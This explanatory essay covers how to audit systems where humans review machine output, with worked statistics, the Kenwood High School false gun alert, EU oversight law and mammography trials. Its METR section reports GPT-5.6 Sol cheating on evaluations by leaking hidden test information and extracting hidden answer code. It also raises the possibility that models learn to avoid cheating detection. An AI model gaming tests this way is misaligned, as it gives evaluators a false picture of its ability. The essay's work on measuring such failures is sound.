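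Suppose an AI gives a yes-or-no answer to 1,000 cases and is wrong about 100 of them. The reviewers correct 20 of those errors, accept the other 80 and leave all the correct answers alone. If the developer then uses the reviewed answers as labels to test the AI, the AI agrees with 980 of the 1,000, so its accuracy appears to be 98% when it is really 90%.

A rival AI that makes only 50 mistakes on the same cases would score lower on this test. If it makes none of the first AI's mistakes, it disagrees with the labels on its own 50 errors and on the 80 wrong labels, so it scores 87%. Even if all 50 of its errors matched wrong labels, it would score only 97%. A buyer who relied on the test would therefore choose the first AI, which makes twice as many mistakes.

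Training on the reviewers' labels can then make the override rate even less informative. Suppose the reviewers caught the 20 errors that were easy to see, and the next version learns their labels perfectly. It no longer makes those errors but still makes the other 80, which the reviewers can't recognise. The override rate on similar cases would fall from 2% to zero, although 8% of the AI's answers would still be wrong. If the reviewers' later decisions also became training labels, neither review nor retraining would reveal the remaining errors.

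The loop is harmless only to the extent that the labels contain information from outside it, such as biopsy results. More reviewers won't help much if they all see the same suggestion before they decide. A developer who trained a gunshot detector on the opinions of San José's police listener would have had a similar problem.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result of an automatically scored test can still depend on how someone interprets doubtful successes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. On a set of software tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

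By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
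|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its submissions were the same. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants to know how often the model will finish a task properly. This rule may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating attempts as successes may overstate its ability, because the model may not have been able to do those tasks. Dropping the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

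METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement, which seems right. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may result from how the test was set up.

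All three rules assume that METR identified the cheating correctly, so undetected cheating counts as a success under each of them. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate, since the model could be honest or the test could be missing its cheating.

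METR's own judgement had limited outside scrutiny. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Reviewers can also catch an error and still fail to prevent its consequences. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was holding a bag of Doritos while waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The school's gun detection software, made by Omnilert, raised an alert.

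The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert's monitoring team reviewed the image first and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and within two minutes two school safety officials and a county police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police with guns drawn handcuffed and searched the students but found no gun.

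Under the school system's procedure, only its safety department could validate or cancel an alert, and other staff were notified for information only. The inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert in a text message and enlarged the video image, which could make it easy to overlook the cancellation message. The principal said she noticed the cancellation message only after the police had cleared the grounds. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the students instead allege, in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, that she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on the claim.

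The recorded result depends on whose decision ends the record:

| Last decision in the record | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Possible gun | False alarm |
| Omnilert's monitoring team | Approved | False alarm |
| The school system's reviewers | Cancelled | Correct dismissal |
| The principal | Reported to police | False alarm |

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive", according to Government Technology, but also said the system had worked as designed. The company told CBS News, in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that its involvement ended when the event was marked as resolved. The county's superintendent also said the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert for people to check. These statements are consistent if "the system" means software that sends anything resembling a gun to a reviewer, but much less convincing if it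 means the whole procedure for keeping students safe.

Omnilert's team approved the image, but the school system's reviewers recognised the bag. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, so the school system's reviewers apparently rejected it despite both the high rating and the earlier human approval. This is good evidence that reviewers don't always defer to the software or to earlier reviewers, at least when they can check an image in seconds. Omnilert said that the lighting made the bag look like a gun, but the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

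After the lawsuit, Omnilert said what happened to the students should not have happened and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is a sensible requirement, but it applies to everyone who receives an alert, and 15 people had received this one, including 10 police personnel. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people get alerts, having staff use the company's app instead of text messages, and training executive staff and police twice a year. The school system said it had trained administrators before switching the software on, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

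The students' lawyer says that the software produces 12 false positives a day in the county, or about one every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit also cites the inspector general as saying that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The Banner reports only that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These measures could differ because an alert on a police officer's holstered gun, for example, would correctly identify a gun but not require a call.

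Neither measure covers guns the software misses, because reviewers see only the images it flags. CBS News reported that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

### Legal duties of human oversight

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the students want a court to stop Baltimore County's schools from using Omnilert until the schools improve their training and procedures. The European Union has tried to set such requirements in advance. Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many applications in policing, employment and education.

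Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

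These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review before using the system.

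The experiments with wrong suggestions support Green's first point. They also suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since the physicians trained to evaluate LLM output still did worse when it contained errors. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch, so a provider could meet its wording with a warning and an override button that reviewers seldom use. The requirement for two people to confirm a biometric match is more demanding, but it adds less protection if both see the AI's match before they judge.

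Other legal scholars are more hopeful. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that people can have roles besides correcting errors, such as taking responsibility for a decision or treating the person affected with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify the role and give people the means to perform it. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption, for example by having groups make decisions and justify them.

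These replies give good reasons to keep people involved, but an agency that keeps a reviewer for the sake of dignity can't cite that reviewer as proof of accuracy. Green's demand for evidence still holds, and Kenwood shows why that evidence should cover more than the reviewers' judgement. The school system's reviewers judged the alert correctly within two minutes, but a rehearsal with a fake alert might have revealed that someone could miss the cancellation and call the police.

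## How to audit a system that includes human judgement

A rehearsal can show that a procedure fails, but not how often. To measure that, an auditor needs a record of what the machine and each person decided in ordinary cases, and must then determine which decisions were right. Keeping the record is fairly easy, but checking the decisions takes much more work because the missed targets are scattered among thousands of cases that nobody thought worth a second look.

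### What to record

This invented record covers one gunshot alert.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:14:05 | Machine: score 0.71, threshold 0.60 |
| 21:14:40 | Reviewer, from the clip alone: unsure |
| 21:16:10 | Reviewer changes the call to confirmed after a resident phones about shots |
| 21:40 | Officers find no casings or witnesses |
| Next day | Video from a shop shows a firecracker |

The reviewer couldn't tell by ear whether the sound was a gunshot, and changed the call because of a resident who had probably heard the same firecracker. Anyone who saw only the final call would think the reviewer had recognised a gunshot. With the full record, an auditor can score the machine's alert as a false alarm, the reviewer as unsure, and the combined result as a false detection.

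The reviewer must record an initial judgement before receiving any other information, to limit the effect of expectation. Any later change should be added as a new entry with the time, the person responsible and the reason, and should never overwrite the earlier one. The machine's scores are also worth keeping for at least a sample of the cases below its threshold, because without them nobody can work out how a lower threshold would have changed the results.

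The verification entry should record how someone checked the case, whether they knew the earlier calls, and why they chose that case, which is needed to correct for verification bias. Checkers also need an "unresolved" option, which the College of Policing's labels for facial recognition don't include.

Some organisations would prefer to audit only the machine. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises people who sell and promote software that helps lawyers find documents relevant to a lawsuit for suggesting that only the software needed validation and that manual review should remain exempt. If an audit exempted the reviewer in the example, the published hit rate would be the machine's 90%, although the whole system detects only 60% of targets.

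### Counting rules and bounds

An auditor should report accuracy separately for the machine, the reviewer and the whole system, and should set the counting rules before seeing any results. The rules need to cover how to count unsure calls, what counts as a target, whose decision is final, and how long to wait for late evidence. Anyone who sets the rules afterwards can pick the most flattering ones. In the bullet comparisons, that choice could move the false alarm rate from 66% to 0.7%.

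An audit with unresolved cases should report the lowest and highest possible precision. Suppose police can settle only 65 of the example's 105 confirmed alerts, and 40 of those prove to be targets. Precision is 38% (40 out of 105) if none of the unresolved alerts are targets, and 76% (80 out of 105) if all of them are. Dropping the 40 unresolved alerts would give 62%, but this assumes that they include the same share of targets as the settled ones.

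When calculating the hit rate, an unresolved case can be a possible hit or a possible miss. Suppose that checks on all the other cases find 30 missed targets and leave 20 cases unresolved. In the worst case, every unresolved confirmation was a false alarm and every other unresolved case was a missed target, so the system detected 40 of 90 targets, or 44%. In the best case, the reverse is true and it detected 80 of 110, or 73%. Sampling more cases wouldn't narrow this range, because the checkers have already examined the unresolved cases and couldn't decide.

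### How many cases to check

Auditors usually can't check every case, so they check a sample, which adds uncertainty. In the earlier example, an auditor checked every confirmed alert and a random 5% of the other 9,895 cases. The sample contained 2 missed targets. Multiplying by 20 gave an estimate of 40 missed targets and the correct hit rate of 60%, but an estimate based on only 2 missed targets is very uncertain.

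Finding two missed targets in the sample gives only a weak estimate of the hit rate, as the exact Poisson interval, a standard method for small counts, shows. An auditor would find two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if samples of this size contained 7.2 missed targets on average, and two or more only 2.5% of the time if they contained 0.24. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.24 to 7.2 missed targets in the sample, or from about 5 to 144 among all the unconfirmed cases. With 60 hits, the hit rate could be anywhere from 29% to 93%.

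A larger random sample helps, but checking cases where misses are likely helps more. The 480 alerts that the reviewer dismissed or was unsure about make up only 5% of the unconfirmed cases but contain 30 of the 40 missed targets. An auditor could check all 480, plus a random 20% of the 9,415 cases without alerts.

| Checks on unconfirmed cases | Number checked | Missed targets found | Estimated hit rate | 95% interval |
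|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 495 | 2 | 60% | 29% to 93% |
| Larger random sample | 2,363 | 10 | 59% | 44% to 75% |
| All 480 alerts and 20% of the rest | 2,363 | 30 + 2 | 60% | 48% to 66% |

The last two plans take the same amount of work, but the last one gives an interval little more than half as wide. The 30 misses among the alerts are certain, so the auditor multiplies only the 2 found in the sample of cases without alerts, and only by 5. Unresolved cases in that sample are multiplied too. If the auditor couldn't settle 3 of those cases, the worst case would count 5 misses in the sample instead of 2, and the lower end of the interval would drop from 48% to 40%.

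An auditor on a small budget could check only the 585 alerts, which would cost slightly less than the first plan. The auditor would learn exactly how the reviewer performed, confirming 60 of the 90 targets that triggered alerts, but would learn nothing about the targets the machine missed. For gunshot detection, someone would have to collect the clips before the company deletes them.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) discusses the same problem for software that sorts items into categories. Simple random sampling gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimate varies a lot from sample to sample when errors are rare. Dividing the cases into groups, or sampling the likely errors more heavily, can reduce this variation. The ideal sampling plan requires knowing the errors in advance, so an auditor has to rely on a clue to where they are,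 such as a machine score just below the threshold. The auditor also has to record each case's chance of selection.

Even a well-designed sample may contain too few errors. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers evaluated an automated scanner that reads transcripts of AI agents' work for signs of flaws in benchmarks. They expected real violations to be rare, so for each benchmark they aimed to have people check 25 flagged transcripts and 25 unflagged ones. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 verified violations, and their estimates of the scanner's hit rate had wide confidence intervals.

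A margin of error that sounds tight can be useless for estimating the hit rate. In legal document review, "elusion" is the share of relevant documents left among those nobody reviewed. Lawyers favour a sample of 2,399 documents, which can estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number. The larger random sample in the table is almost the same size, but 2 percentage points of 9,895 cases is 198 cases, about five times the number of missed targets. The actual interval for the hit rate is narrower than that margin implies, but it still runs from 44% to 75%.

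These intervals are simple because the auditor checked every confirmed alert. If the auditor had sampled those too, the number of hits would also be uncertain. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares several ways to use samples of different parts of a collection to calculate an interval for the hit rate, which lawyers call recall.

### Seeding known targets

Auditors can avoid searching for misses by planting targets themselves. Police do this when they send volunteers on the Blue Watchlist past a camera. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta,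 Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

They asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they had picked the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a hiding place that no terrorist would choose, such as the top of a small purse.

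Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the projected threats on average. If they caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones, and real attackers may hide things even better. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the score probably overestimates detection of real threats but is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on it also do well in a certification test. The overestimate could be large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. Those rates are compatible with an 88% hit rate only if the tests or the screeners were very different.

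An audit that measures the hit rate on planted threats also needs to measure the false alarm rate on harmless bags, since a screener who stopped every bag would have a 100% hit rate. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, therefore planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they mixed these cases, under fictitious names, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

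The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits. Planting cases slowly kept the work realistic, because it raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. But it also left a small sample, so the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 55% to 82%.

Planting more targets would narrow the interval but could change the behaviour that the auditor wants to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search displays of letters for a rare T or O. When the researchers added displays that usually contained one of the two letters, the hit rate for that letter on the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the hit rate for the other letter hardly changed. In another experiment, the hit rate did not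 rise for a letter that never appeared in the extra displays.

An airport that planted mostly handguns might therefore get better at finding handguns and no better at finding bombs, even though its score would look like evidence of general vigilance. Becker and colleagues caution that their letters were much simpler than real threats. They also note that performance data from threat image projection are classified, so outsiders can't easily check whether the same thing happens at airports.

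### When targets are rare

Planting targets raises hit rates partly because people are bad at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

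Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in trained screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, so practice doesn't seem to remove it. People may also adjust to the frequency of each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played a game searching for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

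This is a problem for the half-and-half trial that Cazares recommended, which assumes that the hit rate and the false alarm rate stay the same when targets become rare. That assumption is reasonable for a machine with a fixed threshold, but not for a person. Six of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, so a half-and-half test would have put the hit rate at 88% when it was 70% in the clinic.

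A stricter threshold could explain part of the difference, because the radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, on 20% of the normal mammograms compared with 27% in the laboratory. But if they had discriminated equally well in both settings, a stricter threshold would have raised the miss rate only to about 17%. Measured discrimination (d′) was 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. With so few cases, that gap could be due to chance, or the radiologists may have discriminated less well in their daily work. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than the share of cancers, though they doubt that the radiologists were less motivated when they thought the patients were real.

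Lapses of attention would reduce discrimination. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses of rare targets mainly to such lapses. But Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that searchers could readily avoid most of these misses, which suggests that an "undo" button might help. The effect may vary a good deal with the task, so an auditor should measure it on the real job.

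The relevant measure is how rare targets are among the cases that reviewers see. In the invented example, only 1% of all cases are targets, but the reviewer sees only alerts, and 15% of those are targets. Targets are therefore less rare for this reviewer than for radiologists in breast screening. At Baltimore County's schools, fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police, so reviewers there face much the same conditions as the radiologists.

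### A blind second review

A second reviewer can assess the same evidence without knowing the machine's score, the first reviewer's decision or the outcome. The sample should mix confirmed and dismissed cases, or the second reviewer will guess what the first one decided. Germany's breast screening programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

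A machine can be one of the independent readers. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a case went to the consensus conference if the AI's risk score was high enough, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement preserves a human judgement that the AI can't have influenced.

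The number of errors a second reviewer catches depends on why the first reviewer made them. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish random errors from errors that recur whenever a target appears in a particular place in a particular scene. In the invented example, the first reviewer failed to confirm 30 of the 90 alerted targets. If those failures were random, a second reviewer of equal skill would confirm 20 of the 30, raising the system's hit rate from 60% to 80%. The second reviewer would also confirm about 41 more false alarms, and precision would fall from 57% to 48%. If poor recordings caused all the failures, the second reviewer would confirm none of the 30.

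*Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that when people search for a T among Ls, their misses are largely random. A T is clear once someone looks at it, so this may not hold for a muffled bang. The mammograms suggest a mixture of random and systematic misses. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader missed each of the other eight.

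A second opinion still isn't ground truth, because both reviewers could mistake the same firecracker for a gun.

### Agreement between reviewers

Organisations often report how well their reviewers agree, because they can measure it without any ground truth. The raw percentage is misleading when targets are rare. Two reviewers who each confirmed a random 1% of alerts would agree about 98% of the time, because they would both dismiss nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

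kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers in the example each confirm 105 of the 585 alerts, with 80 in common. Each has confirmed 25 alerts that the other did not, so they agree on 535 alerts, or 91.5%. Chance alone would produce agreement on 70.5%, because each reviewer confirms 17.9% of the alerts and leaves 82.1% unconfirmed. Kappa is (0.915 − 0.705) ÷ (1 − 0.705), or 0.71.

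Disagreements between reviewers set a minimum for their combined errors. If an unsure call counts as no detection, one of the two reviewers must be wrong about each of the 50 alerts they disagree on, so they make at least 50 errors between them. High agreement doesn't show that reviewers are accurate, however. If the second reviewer had made the same calls as the first, kappa would be 1, but both would have confirmed 45 false alarms and failed to confirm 30 targets.

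AI can increase agreement by giving everyone the same suggestion. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% with AI help. Their accuracy also improved a great deal, which means much of the new agreement was probably on the right answer. But when the AI was wrong, readers still followed it at least 70% of the time. An auditor who wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore calculate it from the calls reviewers made before they saw the AI's output.

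### Following up the negatives

Doctors can't biopsy every woman whose mammogram looks clear, but they can wait and see who develops cancer. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* reports between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screenings in programmes that screen every two years.

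Some interval cancers occur without any mistake by the reader. In *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989) re-examined the mammograms of 158 Dutch cases. They judged that the screening had missed 26% because of a technical fault or a reader's error. Another 58% had shown no suspicious signs at the screening, and 16% were invisible on mammograms even at diagnosis. An auditor measuring the whole programme's hit rate can reasonably count all 158 as misses, but only the 26% count against the reader or the equipment.

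Some missed cancers are found only at the next screening. When radiologists in Norway reviewed earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancers were later found by screening, they classified 22% as missed and another 32% as having shown minor or unspecific signs. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes this review as "informed", meaning the radiologists knew about the cancer, and that knowledge makes a faint shadow look obvious. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed cancers from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew the outcome. A fairer method is to mix the old mammograms with normal ones and not tell the radiologist which are which.

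Auditors can also use follow-up to test a machine. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 25% of the mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the cancer's precise location in 58% of those mammograms, or about 15% of all the interval cancers. In the other flagged mammograms, a radiologist who checked the mark might have found nothing there and dismissed it. An auditor therefore needs to record the location of each alert as well as the result.

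### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, used follow-up to compare two whole systems. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

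| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Before the trial ended, the researchers set a rule that AI support would pass if it raised the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 12% lower, and the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support passed because the upper end of the interval was below the 20% limit, but it would have failed with a limit of 15%. The trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the difference could easily be chance.

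The hit rate improved by a statistically significant amount, but about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers.

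Chance may explain some of this gap. Women in the standard group may also have had cancers that were still hidden when follow-up ended, in which case the table overstates the hit rate of standard screening. If that group really had 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, its hit rate was only 63%. Or the AI may have helped to find tumours that would never have caused harm, which count as hits even though finding them doesn't benefit the patient. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening would provide better evidence, since the hidden cancers should then appear in the standard group.

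The MASAI trial is a good model for an audit because it measured the AI and the radiologists together, on real patients, against standard practice. It can't show how much the radiologists contributed, because they saw the AI's marks while reading the mammograms. To measure that, the radiologists would have had to record an initial judgement without seeing the marks, as they did in ScreenTrustCAD.

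Follow-up works for cancer screening because a missed tumour often grows until somebody finds it. Police could similarly check whether people they arrest elsewhere had recently walked past a facial recognition camera without setting off an alert. But if a gunshot hits nothing and nobody reports it, there is nothing to follow up. A city could fire test shots at known times and places to estimate the hit rate. Those tests wouldn't show whether an unexplained bang on an empty street was a gunshot, so the city would still have to publish a best and a worst case for precision.
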